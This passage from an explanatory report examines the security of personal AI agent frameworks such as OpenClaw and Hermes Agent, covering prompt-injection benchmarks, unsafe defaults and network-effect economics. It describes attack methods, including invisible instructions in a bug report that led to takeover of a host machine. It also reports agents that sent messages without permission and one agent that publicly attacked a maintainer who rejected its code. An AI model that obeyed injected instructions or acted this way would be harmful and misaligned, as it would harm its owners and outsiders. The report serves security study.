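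Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, varied the language model as well as the agent. They compared OpenClaw with NemoClaw and with SeClaw, a pared-down OpenClaw with added defences. They built 406 tasks, each with an attack placed in something the agent uses, such as a skill, a saved memory or a document the user asked it to read. In most tasks they planted fake passwords and searched the agent's replies, outgoing messages, logs and other outputs for them. The percentages below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

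| Language model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

SeClaw was clearly safer than OpenClaw with OpenAI's two models but hardly safer with the other three. Switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw improved safety as much as keeping GPT-5.4 and moving to SeClaw. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw was worse at resisting instructions hidden in documents, failing 71% of the time against OpenClaw's 58%. Niu and colleagues attribute some of SeClaw's worse results to the structured forms it makes the model fill in when sending something. A model that had left passwords out of its free text put them in the required field.

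The largest improvement came from removing support for plugins bundled with skills. Attacks through these plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because the plugin's code runs without going through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins, but its users also lose the legitimate ones. NemoClaw's near-tie with OpenClaw is a reason to doubt that protective wrappers add much security, although Niu and colleagues tested a March version, when NemoClaw was new. Both these tests also came before OpenClaw 2.0.

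Most commercial versions of OpenClaw did worse than the original in a security test. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 205 harmful or suspicious instructions to OpenClaw and to five products that Chinese companies had built on it. OpenClaw carried out 40 of them, about 20%. The other products carried out between 16%, for MiniMax's MaxClaw, and 55%, for Tencent's QClaw, which runs inside Tencent's own security sandbox.

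The products used different models, which accounts for only part of the gap. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 50 of the instructions and KimiClaw carried out 84. Wang and colleagues also define attacks broadly. Of OpenClaw's 40 failures, 26 involved gathering information, such as listing network settings, which an administrator might routinely ask for. The test is better evidence of how the products rank than of how dangerous any of them is.

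Two benchmarks compare OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, the framework that overtook it on OpenRouter. *CoSec* (2026), which tests agents in community settings, ran both frameworks with the same five models and counted rule breaches. Hermes committed more with every model, including 142 to OpenClaw's 61 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 818 to 563 in total. *LITMUS* (2026) found that switching frameworks while keeping the same model changed the rate of successful attacks by about 12 percentage points on average, while the gap between the best and worst models was 31 points on OpenClaw and 42 on Hermes. So users who left OpenClaw for Hermes did not get a safer agent, judging by *CoSec*, and users of either framework could probably have gained more safety by choosing a more resistant model.

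None of these tests covers LangChain, and it is hard to see how they could, because LangChain is a set of parts and the finished agent's behavior depends on what the programmer builds with them.

### Flaws and the people looking for them

Running the same attacks on every product removes one bias in advisory counts. The number of flaws on record is roughly the number in the code multiplied by the share that people have found. If a famous program has 500 flaws and researchers have found 80% of them, 400 are on record. If an obscure program has 1,000 flaws and researchers have found 1% of them, ten are on record. If both developers fix everything reported to them, the famous program has 100 flaws left and the obscure one has 990.

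PraisonAI, a much smaller agent framework, shows how much scrutiny can raise a project's advisory count. Costa analysed the 1,352 advisories published for Python packages in the first half of 2026 in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*. PraisonAI had about 8,400 GitHub stars and 120 of the advisories, more than any other project. They came in bursts, including 38 on a single day, and many followed the same detailed format, which suggests that someone was working through the code systematically. A fixed version was already available for all 120. LangChain and its sister packages had many times PraisonAI's stars but only six advisories, so a more popular project evidently doesn't always get more scrutiny. Costa writes for Safety, a company that sells data on software flaws and so benefits from concern about them.

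Scrutiny of software in general has also risen. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for all software between January and late September 2026, compared with about 3,500 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the 2026 total. A framework that became famous in 2026 would have collected more advisories than an equally flawed one that became famous in 2023.

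The severity of the flaws reported in popular agent frameworks is the best evidence that they aren't explained by attention alone. Researchers have also searched mature Python packages thoroughly and found mostly minor flaws. Costa found that 3% of the 29 advisories for aiohttp, a widely used networking library, were high or critical, compared with 83% for PraisonAI. The figure was 71% for AI tools as a group and 45% for other Python software. About a third of OpenClaw's advisories were high or critical, which is below both group averages, but its maintainers helped rate them and it isn't a Python package. The comparison supports the view that agent frameworks are weaker than established software, but it isn't evidence about whether they are weaker than the agents that companies write for themselves.

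Researchers designed most of the shared attack tests around OpenClaw and products descended from it, so the tests could easily miss a weakness peculiar to a rival. Some *LITMUS* cases, for example, had to be rewritten before they would work on Hermes.

### What is known about in-house agents

A company that finds a flaw in its own claims-handling agent has no outside users to warn, so it fixes the flaw without publishing an advisory. In-house agents therefore have no published advisories, whether or not they are secure.

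In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues provided a rare look at the security of proprietary agents by trying to break into two products whose developers had worked under stricter coding standards and reviews than most open projects have. One was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed repairs. The researchers hid instructions in a report, formatted so that a person reading the page couldn't see them. The developers had limited the agent to a short list of commands, but some of those could launch others, which let the researchers take control of the machine that hosted the agent. From there they could reach copies of customers' code. The development team had assumed that users who submitted a report to the agent were consenting to anything it then did.

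The other product let customers design their own chatbots. The researchers could run programs on the company's servers and found internal certificates in the supposedly isolated environment. Data from one session persisted into later ones. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses resembled those of open-source frameworks.

These two products show that private code and formal review don't guarantee a safe agent, but two are too few to estimate how often in-house agents have such flaws. Both were also built for many outside customers and could run code, while the insurer's claims agent and most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues studied are much more restricted.

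Nobody has published a test that runs the same attacks on a sample of in-house agents and on OpenClaw set up for the same jobs. It is therefore unknown how much safer the typical bespoke system is, or whether it is safer at all with the same access. The public tests suggest that any advantage would come largely from leaving features out. SeClaw and IronClaw gained much of their safety this way, and a company that gives its agent three tools instead of a whole computer is doing the same.

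## How network effects let a less safe product win

Leaving features out makes an agent safer but cuts its users off from what other people have built. OpenClaw's users can install skills that strangers wrote, connect the agent to many chat apps and follow other people's tutorials. The insurer's claims agent has none of this, and a small hardened alternative usually has less of it. Economists call this advantage a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. In the 1980s they worked out how this can put a worse product ahead of a better one and keep it there.

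### Why popularity can feed itself

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described three ways a product gains from having more users. A telephone becomes more useful with every household that joins the network. A personal computer gains indirectly, because programmers write more software for a machine that more people own. The owner of a common make of car can find a mechanic more easily than the owner of a rare one.

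In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer gains r + v(y) − p from a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of people the buyer expects to use it, v(y) is the value of that network, and p is the price. Each extra user adds to v, but less than the one before. Buyers choose before they know how many others will join, so Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which buyers' expectations turn out right. When rival products don't work together, there can be several such outcomes. The market can split evenly if everyone expects it to, or one seller can dominate because everyone expects it to and will therefore pay more for its product. One seller can take the whole market only if network effects are strong compared with what people would pay for the product alone.

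Katz and Shapiro's products are identical apart from their networks, so their model shows why one of several equally good products might win. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, let the products differ. People arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace worn-out equipment with technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff is a fixed personal value plus a gain, r, for every earlier adopter of the same technology. The first arrivals follow their own tastes, so the lead changes at random, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. But someone who prefers B by a margin m will still choose A once A's lead exceeds m/r. If the margin is 2 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, a lead of more than 20 is enough.

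After that, everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary, notes that Arthur proved this lock-in happens sooner or later. Nobody can predict at the outset which technology will win, because that depends on accidents of timing, and the winner doesn't have to be the better one in the long run. Small incentives don't reverse the result, because they would have to make up for the whole lead. The people in Arthur's model make no mistakes, because they know every payoff when they choose.

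These ideas met resistance. Arthur rewrote the paper 14 times in six years, according to IIASA, the research institute where he wrote it. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), warns that people who try to anticipate what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

Some products also have two groups of users who need each other. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) gives the example of video game consoles. Players want a console with games, and studios want a console with players, so a new console has to attract both before either has much reason to come. Companies often solve this by charging one group little or nothing and earning their money from the other. They can also compete by offering studios better programming tools, which brings in more games and draws the studios'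 attention away from rival consoles.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that economists have modelled network effects badly and applied them too widely. In their view, ownership and contracts can deal with many of these effects. For example, the owner of a better product can pay early customers to join and recover the money later. This remedy is weaker for free software, because a project that charges nothing has no later income to cover the payments. A company that earns its money elsewhere may still be willing to pay.

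### What a popular agent offers its users

People gain almost nothing directly from others using the same personal assistant. Unlike a telephone, OpenClaw is useful even if nobody else has it, since its user can message it on WhatsApp. The shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0 may change this for teams, because their members need to use the same program.

The indirect effects are easier to see. Skill authors want readers, so they write for the agent that most people have, and their skills then attract more users to that agent. Popular agents also gain more integrations, the code that connects an agent to a chat app, a calendar or a bank. Someone who wants their agent to work with an obscure messaging service will usually write the integration for the agent they already run, and everyone else who runs it benefits. Popular agents also collect tutorials and answers to common questions. Katz and Shapiro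 mention in a footnote that buyers find information about popular brands more easily, and that some take a large market share as a sign of quality.

When users and skill authors both pay nothing, the competition through effort that Rochet and Tirole describe matters more than price. A registry that requires a review before publication takes up authors' time, and an agent that asks for approval at every step tries users' patience. A safer product can therefore burden both groups more than a less safe one.

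Language models create a newer kind of network effect in the software they help write, because they learn to program from public code, which contains more examples of popular products. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a test in which coding assistants, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, built the same applications with different combinations of frameworks. The assistants succeeded mostly with a few dominant frameworks and failed repeatedly with niche ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models also tend to choose widely used libraries without being told to. This could produce a feedback loop in which more code uses the popular libraries and later models learn from that code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models overlooked less popular libraries that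 did the same job. A new toolkit designed for security would start out as one of these less popular libraries.

It is uncertain how much this matters for agents. The 2025 framework test used Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now several generations old. Willison suspects that a few thousand tokens of instructions are enough to teach a model a new programming language, since most languages resemble older ones. If so, the makers of a new agent framework could close much of the gap by shipping a good skill with it. Engineers in the Temporal survey also chose OpenAI's Agents SDK more often than LangChain. LangChain is more than two years older, so it should have been far ahead if models' familiarity with a framework decided what people built with.

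### A worked example

A calculation shows how network effects and misjudged risk combine. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real product. Suppose 100 people each choose between a popular agent, A, and a safer one, B. A does more and is easier to set up, but it exposes its owner to a larger expected loss (the chance of an incident multiplied by the harm it would cause). Users of A greatly underestimate that loss. Each person also gains 0.1 for every user of the same product.

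| | Popular A | Safer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the agent does | 10 | 8 |
| Effort of setting it up and running it | 1 | 3 |
| Expected loss as users see it | 1 | 0.5 |
| True expected loss | 5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff before network effects, as users see it | 8 | 4.5 |
| True payoff before network effects | 4 | 4.5 |

If n people use A, a user expects a value of 8 + 0.1n from A and 4.5 + 0.1(100 − n) from B. These are equal at n = 32.5, the tipping point above which A attracts the rest of the market. If A starts with 33 users, everyone ends up with A. If users saw the risk correctly, they would expect only 4 + 0.1n from A, and the tipping point would rise to 52.5.

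The outcome therefore depends on how many users A starts with and what people believe about its risk. Suppose A starts with 40 users. If people underestimate the risk, they value A at 12 points and B at 10.5, so B's users move to A. If they knew the true risk, they would value A at 8 points, and A's users would move to B. If A starts with 60 users, it wins even when people know the true risk, because its payoff is then 10 points and B's is 8.5.

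Suppose that A has all 100 users and a news report reveals the true risk. Each user gets 14 points from A and would get 14.5 if everyone moved to B together. But a user who moved alone would get 4.6, so nobody moves first. Nobody would move first even if the true loss were 14, because staying would bring 5 points and leaving alone 4.6. This is lock-in in Arthur's sense, and information alone doesn't undo it.

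Full compatibility removes that obstacle. If every skill and integration works with both A and B, each user gets the network benefit from all 100 people whichever product they choose, so the choice depends only on the products themselves.

| | Users underestimate A's risk | Users see A's risk correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Products incompatible | A wins if it starts above 32.5 users | A wins if it starts above 52.5 users |
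| Products fully compatible | A wins, 18 to 14.5 | B wins, 14.5 to 14 |

Lock-in and misjudged risk are therefore separate causes and need separate remedies. Making it easier to switch helps people who want to leave but would lose too much by switching alone, while making the danger visible helps people who would have chosen differently if they had understood it. In the example, B is certain to win only with both remedies.

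Partial compatibility can even hurt the safer product. Suppose B starts with 80 of the 100 users, so its network protects it. If people still underestimate the risk and more than about 42% of the network benefit carries over between the products, B loses all its users to A, because B's larger network no longer outweighs A's apparent advantages. If people judged the risk correctly but A already had all the users, B would need more than 95% compatibility to win any of them, because its true advantage is only half a point. If the difference in safety were larger, B would need less compatibility.

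The example also simplifies by assuming that every extra user adds the same value. Katz and Shapiro assume that each one adds less than the one before, which is probably closer to the truth for skills, since someone who can already choose among five good calendar skills gains little from a sixth. In that case a small rival could offer most of what matters to users without matching the leader's whole catalogue.

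### How hard it is to leave an agent

Adopters in Arthur's model keep their choice for good, which is a reasonable assumption for factory machinery. Users of an agent can switch at any time, so the strength of the lock-in depends on their switching costs, which are the time, money and lost work that a move involves. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises the standard theory, in which companies attract new customers with low prices and then profit from them once switching costs are high. OpenClaw is free, so its developers have no price to raise, but high switching costs would still protect them from losing users over poor security.

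Users who switch assistants lose, most obviously, the old one's memory of them. An assistant that has learned its owner's habits over a year is worth more than a new one. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that such memories will tie people to the leading companies, but less so where people can take their history elsewhere.

OpenClaw's users can take their assistant's memory to another product because OpenClaw stores it as ordinary text files on their own computers. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes how the set-up program for Hermes Agent looks for an OpenClaw folder and offers to import it, showing the owner a preview first. The importer copies the assistant's persona, long-term and daily memories, notes on the user, skills and choice of model. It can also copy the credentials for services such as Telegram, Discord and Slack, but WhatsApp needs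 a new pairing by QR code. Scheduled jobs, plugins and automatic triggers don't carry over, and the importer archives their settings for the owner to rebuild by hand. Someone who mostly chats with the assistant could therefore move in one sitting, but rebuilding thirty scheduled jobs and a dozen plugins would take considerable work.

The owner can also keep OpenClaw while trying Hermes, since the importer copies the files. Economists call using several platforms at once multihoming. *The Economics of Platforms* (Jullien and Sand-Zantman, 2020) lists it among the things that allow platforms to compete despite network effects, along with product differences and changes in users' beliefs. In the worked example, each person had to choose one product, which made the market more likely to tip than if some people used both.

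The same Hermes plugin imports set-ups from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Katz and Shapiro would call it an adapter, a device that one company builds to make its product work with a rival's. Their example is a program that let Honeywell's mainframes run software written for IBM's. A company can build an adapter without the leader's consent, whereas a common standard requires all the companies involved to agree. Katz and Shapiro expect the leader to resist compatibility and its smaller rivals to want it. An open project can do little to resist, because anyone can read its code and see where it keeps its files.

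Switching is harder for developers who have written their own program on top of LangChain, because they have to rewrite code. Even so, two of Pan and colleagues' teams had switched frameworks on their way into production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will make switching easier by doing the migration themselves. It also predicts that agents will be able to recreate large parts of a rival's plugin library, so a platform's trustworthiness will matter more than the size of its catalogue. That would favour safer products if users can tell which ones are trustworthy.

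### One skill format for many agents

Skills are the best test of whether network effects lock agent users in, because they are what OpenClaw has most of, yet the SKILL.md format lets other agents use them. OpenAI added skills to Codex's documentation within days of the format becoming an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, announced that it had taken on the format as a project donated by Anthropic. Katz and Shapiro would not expect a leader to give its format away. Anthropic possibly did so because it sells access to its models, and so gains from useful skills even when people run them elsewhere.

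*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nine can use skills. OpenCode even searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills, so any skill a user has installed for Claude Code works in OpenCode without changes. Small differences remain, such as where each agent looks for a project's skills. According to *@skills* (2026), one popular installer supports 75 agents, which between them look in 54 different places, and the installer handles these differences automatically.

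A shared file format doesn't guarantee that a skill behaves the same way everywhere. Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out, because it left some fields for each product to interpret. Of the 163 skills for researchers in the *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) library, 25 contain settings meant for a particular agent, and 116 state what environment they need. If an agent's check of those settings fails, the agent may never show the skill to the model. Predicting when a skill written for one agent will be safe and useful on another is an open problem, according to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026).

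Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, checked 138,133 public skills for 31 kinds of defect that could make them harder to reuse, and found at least one in 91.8%. That figure overstates the problem, because the checks include matters of style, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name. Two-thirds of the skills had a weakness in the short description that an agent uses to decide when to load them. These skills were somewhat harder to find in a simple search test, where the right skill came first 82.6% of the time when its description was weak and 88.5% when it was sound. OpenClaw's marketplace, the largest catalogue, had the most defects per skill of the platforms compared, averaging 2.29 against 1.55 for Cursor's.

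Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies relevant to the value of a large catalogue. In one, expert-selected skills raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the models wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the prediction that agents will soon recreate a rival's library, at least for the models tested. In the other, the benefit became unreliable when agents had to find the right skill among 34,000. A short list of good skills may therefore be more useful than an enormous catalogue, and a small project could assemble such a list.

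### When compatibility brings the danger along

A safer product may stop being safer if it can run everything its popular rival runs. SeClaw gained most of its safety by refusing to load plugins, so loading them for compatibility would let the attacks back in. In the worked example, B's true lead under full compatibility is only half a point, so if A's extensions raised B's expected loss from 0.5 to above 1, A would win even among well-informed users. Deno, a JavaScript runtime built around permissions, faced a similar choice over npm packages and eventually supported them.

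Written skills move easily between agents, but plugins run as code inside one program, and the Hermes importer leaves them for the owner to rebuild. Most of the remaining lock-in from extensions therefore comes from plugins, the type that a safer rival has the best reason to refuse.

Moving an assistant to another framework also carries over its owner's safety choices. The Hermes importer translates OpenClaw's rules on when the agent must ask for permission, so an owner who had let OpenClaw approve commands automatically starts in Hermes with approvals off. The importer also copies the list of commands the agent may always run and all the installed skills, including any malicious ones unless something in Hermes catches them.

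*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models these costs for platforms that host other people's agents. After a developer has spent months building for one platform, its owner can raise fees or favour its own product. Developers who foresee this build less. The right to take their work elsewhere protects them, so a platform may gain by granting it. But a record of past success may be out of date on the new platform, and the exported material may contain private data or passwords. Xie concludes that platforms tend to be too closed when openness mainly shifts profits to someone else, and can be too open when moving creates real security costs. He recommends a limited right to export, with checks on what moves and clear liability if something goes wrong. The argument is theoretical, and Xie does not estimate which case is more common.

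For personal agents, the record so far suggests weak lock-in. Myspace lost a large lead to Facebook even though its users needed to be on the same site, although Arthur's page at the Santa Fe Institute gives the two companies as an example of a company getting ahead and locking in a market. OpenClaw's lead depended on weaker network effects, and it soon lost that lead to Hermes Agent. Many of the people who drove Hermes's growth were probably new to agents and had no old assistant to switch from, yet they picked a product that did worse than OpenClaw in the *CoSec* tests. The worked example predicts this pattern when products are nearly compatible and people misjudge the risk, but the same pattern would also appear if people understood the risk well enough and thought the extra features were worth it.

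## Why users and developers accept unsafe defaults

Network effects have little effect on someone choosing a first assistant, because they have no skills to lose and no old setup to move. Many still end up with an agent that can run any command on their computer, because OpenClaw comes that way and most people keep the default settings. When developers choose the defaults, they are therefore choosing for most of their users.

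### A sandbox that owners have to turn on

OpenClaw's sandbox was optional in the February 2026 documentation and still off by default in September, according to the project's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. Turning it on takes a short entry in a settings file and, by default, the container software Docker. On an ordinary installation, the owner also has to build the container's template by pasting about a dozen lines into a terminal. Until they do, sandboxed commands fail with an error message.

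The sandbox interferes with ordinary work. By default, the agent's tools see a separate workspace instead of the owner's folders, so an agent asked to sort the invoices on the desktop can't find them. The container also has no network connection, so any skill that needs to install a package fails. According to OpenClaw, an owner who doesn't want to build a custom template has to give the container a network connection, make its system files writable and run the installation as the container's administrator. Each of these changes removes one of the sandbox's protections.

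A middle setting sandboxes group chats but not the owner's main conversation. This would restrict strangers without inconveniencing the owner, but it also needs Docker, which may be one reason the developers didn't make it the default.

OpenClaw's developers also left approval prompts off and defended the choice. In May, the project described running commands without asking as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Its developers reason that each agent has one trusted owner, who has already decided to let it act. Similar defaults exist outside volunteer projects. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users have to turn on its sandbox themselves, and if the sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

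### What happened when a default became stricter

On 3 March 2026, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that gave new installations on personal computers only a "messaging" set of tools. The agent could chat and send messages, but it couldn't run commands or open files until the owner changed a setting.

CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on an unofficial site, collected reactions from the three days after the safer default was introduced. People on Reddit complained that the agent talked but did nothing. On GitHub, one user reported that it had lost the ability to run commands or read and write files, and another that it couldn't read a file in its own workspace. The article can't show how many users were annoyed, but the official record is consistent with it. The release of 8 March ended the safer default after five days by restoring command and file tools for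 new installations, a change that OpenClaw's *build* (2026) lists among the bug fixes.

The code change, OpenClaw's *fix*, doesn't mention complaints, so their influence is inferred from the timing. The change was only a partial reversal, because the developers chose a "coding" set of tools that was narrower than the unrestricted one. A community guide, openclaw-lighthouse's *Skills not executing after OpenClaw 3.2 / 3.7 upgrade*, advised people whose skills had stopped working to restore the tools and turn off approval prompts, and then, if that didn't help, to turn off the sandbox. A single failed task could therefore lead a careful owner to remove protections that predated the March release.

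OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on the agent's workspace brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents. Steinberger said it was hard to make the product convenient and still safe enough by default. A user whose task fails complains the same day and can say exactly what went wrong, while a user whose passwords leak may not notice for months or connect the leak to the agent. Developers who respond to the feedback they get will probably drift toward looser settings.

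Approval prompts have a similar problem, because people have to answer them while trying to get something done. OpenClaw's developers wrote that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", in which commands run without approval. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes this mode as the default, so the users who tire of prompts are mostly those who were careful enough to turn them on.

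Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, though careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer interruptions the default on several of its plans. It reports that business customers who use this mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

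OpenClaw's developers built something similar, in which a second model can approve low-risk commands and passes doubtful ones to the owner. They made it optional and wrote in *Safer Than YOLO*, "We are not changing the default today." They explained that users should keep the choice, but said they might make it the default for more people if it proved useful.

### Why buyers can't reward safety they can't see

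A new user can tell within ten minutes whether an agent can book a restaurant table. It is much harder to find out whether the agent would resist a hidden instruction on the restaurant's page, and the user can't distinguish an agent that will never leak data from one that hasn't leaked any yet.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars to analyse markets where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls, and the price falls with it, until mostly bad cars are left.

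Agents like OpenClaw are free, but they take effort to set up. Suppose half of the products that advertise strong security really have it, and a user can't tell which half. If this user would spend up to four extra hours on set-up for real protection and none for fake protection, they will spend only about two on a product that advertises it. They will therefore reject a product with real protection that takes three extra hours to configure, even though it would have been worth the effort. Its developers then have less reason to build the protection.

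The analogy isn't exact, because Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, while agent developers often don't. For example, NVIDIA presumably expected NemoClaw's container to help more than it did in one of the tests described earlier. Akerlof also pointed to remedies such as guarantees and brand names, but free software rarely comes with a guarantee, and the best-known product here has the most recorded flaws.

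Warnings don't help buyers much either, because so many are wrong or disputed. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 marked critical, it closed 95. He gives examples of reports that deserved to be closed, such as those that treated an agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability.

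OpenClaw's maintainers decide which security reports count as valid. They usually close a report that shows only prompt injection, unless the attack gets past a login, a sandbox or some other protection that OpenClaw officially provides. An owner whose agent forwards private email because of a planted instruction is harmed whether or not the maintainers accept the report. Someone who reads about a "critical" flaw and then hears that the maintainers rejected it can't easily tell whether the report was nonsense or described a danger they had decided to leave for owners to handle.

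### Harm to other people

In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. Willison reports that the agent then published an attack on him. Shambaugh hadn't installed OpenClaw or agreed to any of its settings. Similarly, an agent with access to its owner's inbox can read whatever friends, patients or customers have written there.

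Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He cited the economist Hal Varian's example that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer from viruses, but hardly a dollar to stop attackers from using that computer against a large company. Anderson also noted that when customers disputed cash machine withdrawals, American banks had to prove the customer was mistaken, while British banks could leave the burden of proof with the customer. The British banks became careless and suffered more fraud.

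The harm from a personal agent falls on its owner and on outsiders, while its developers risk little beyond damage to their reputation. They can change unsafe defaults more easily than anyone else, but they have the least to lose from them. OpenClaw's developers do care about their reputation and have fixed hundreds of flaws, so they have some incentive to be careful, though a weak one.

### Why developers release early

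Anderson also explained why software companies ship first and add security later. In a market that one product is likely to dominate, a company that spends an extra year on security may find a rival already established. A company competing for dominance also has to please the people who write add-ons, and security makes their work harder. He thought shipping quickly and getting things right by the third version was a rational response to the market.

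Richard Gabriel reached a similar conclusion without relying on that kind of competition. In *The Rise of "Worse Is Better"* (1991), he asked why the operating system Unix had beaten better-designed systems. One of his examples was a program that is interrupted while the operating system is doing a long job for it. Designers in the tradition he associated with MIT wanted the system to recover without the program having to do anything. In Unix, the job could fail, and each programmer had to remember to check and try again. This made Unix simpler to write and easy to move to cheap machines. People got used to its faults, and its wide use then created pressure to improve it. Gabriel was never sure he was right, and later argued against his own essay under a pseudonym.

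OpenClaw's sandbox follows the same pattern, since the developers kept the program simple to start and left each owner to finish the security work. Steinberger's account of the project also fits Gabriel's. He writes that people called it insecure but used it anyway, and that companies then put it into production and now help to secure it. Rivals built around security came later.

Early release alone does not explain OpenClaw's success, however. AutoGPT came out earlier and faded, and Hermes Agent came out later and overtook OpenClaw. Many careless projects also came out early, and nobody used them.

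### What users reported and advised

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what OpenClaw users say about security. The researchers began with more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums. Two language models flagged 1,218 posts as possible security reports, and the researchers kept 162 after reading them. They also took 358 issues labelled as security problems from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept the 180 that described something concrete. The 162 Reddit posts were less than 1% of the original sample, which could mean that few people had problems or that few noticed them.

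The researchers found 521 weaknesses in these reports, sometimes several in one report. About 35% concerned access, such as an agent that anyone could reach or one that did more than its owner had allowed. One user connected OpenClaw to two chat apps and found it sending messages without permission. Another 18% exposed private information, 17% involved harmful or unchecked input, including prompt injection, and 12% involved unsafe extensions or other outside code. Some of the harm was only financial. For example, one agent kept repeating a failed step while its owner slept and used about two million tokens in six hours.

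The researchers also collected 543 pieces of advice from the comments under the Reddit posts.

| Protection | Share of the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may access | 27% | Give it a GitHub login that can only propose changes |
| Isolate it | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only access |
| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a record of what it did |
| Be careful with extensions | 12% | Write skills yourself instead of installing them |
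| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep real credentials out of experiments |
| Require human approval | 10% | Have it ask before making changes |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Keep its control page off the public internet |

OpenClaw already supports several of these protections, including isolation and human approval, but leaves owners to turn them on. Akhond and colleagues conclude that users are making up for weak built-in safeguards, and that developers should turn such controls on by default. The advice shows that informed users value the protections, but people who comment on security posts are probably more careful than most. The posts and issues are unconfirmed reports from public forums, where dramatic failures get more attention, so they can't show how common each problem is among all owners.

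### Whether the risk is a reasonable one to take

Many hobbyists may understand the risk and accept it. They can run the agent on a spare computer, give it a new email account and keep it away from their bank. They want an agent to have broad access. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers repeats an argument by Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal, both critics of agents, that limiting an agent's autonomy and access to data takes away what makes it an agent. If they are right about that, it is reasonable for owners to refuse the limits. Steinberger adds that much of OpenClaw's hardening has protected against attacks in shared installations, which most owners never face, and that some of it has taken features away from ordinary users.

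People also get by with other unsafe systems. *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a 2024 forum post, points out that cryptocurrency is full of scams and yet "basically" works, because most users don't lose everything. The post predicted that within two years, millions of people would use agents, even to spend money, even though the agents would still be open to simple prompt injection. A commenter suggested that such systems work because people stick to familiar ways of using them, where the chance of loss is small.

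Accepting the risk of unsafe defaults can be reasonable. Suppose a sandbox, separate accounts and approval prompts would take an owner 16 hours a year in set-up and interruptions. If the owner values an hour at $20, the precautions cost $320 a year. If the chance of a serious incident is 5% a year and an incident would cost the owner $5,000, the expected loss is $250 a year. Precautions that halve the chance would save $125 of that, less than they cost, so it makes sense to skip them.

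The precautions can be worth their cost when the calculation includes losses to other people. If the same incident would also cost the owner's contacts $10,000, the precautions save them another $250 a year on average, and the total saving of $375 is more than the $320 cost. But the owner pays the $320 and gets back only $125, so still has no selfish reason to take them. A hobbyist who keeps the agent on a spare computer with an empty inbox mostly avoids putting others at risk, but one who connects a real inbox doesn't.

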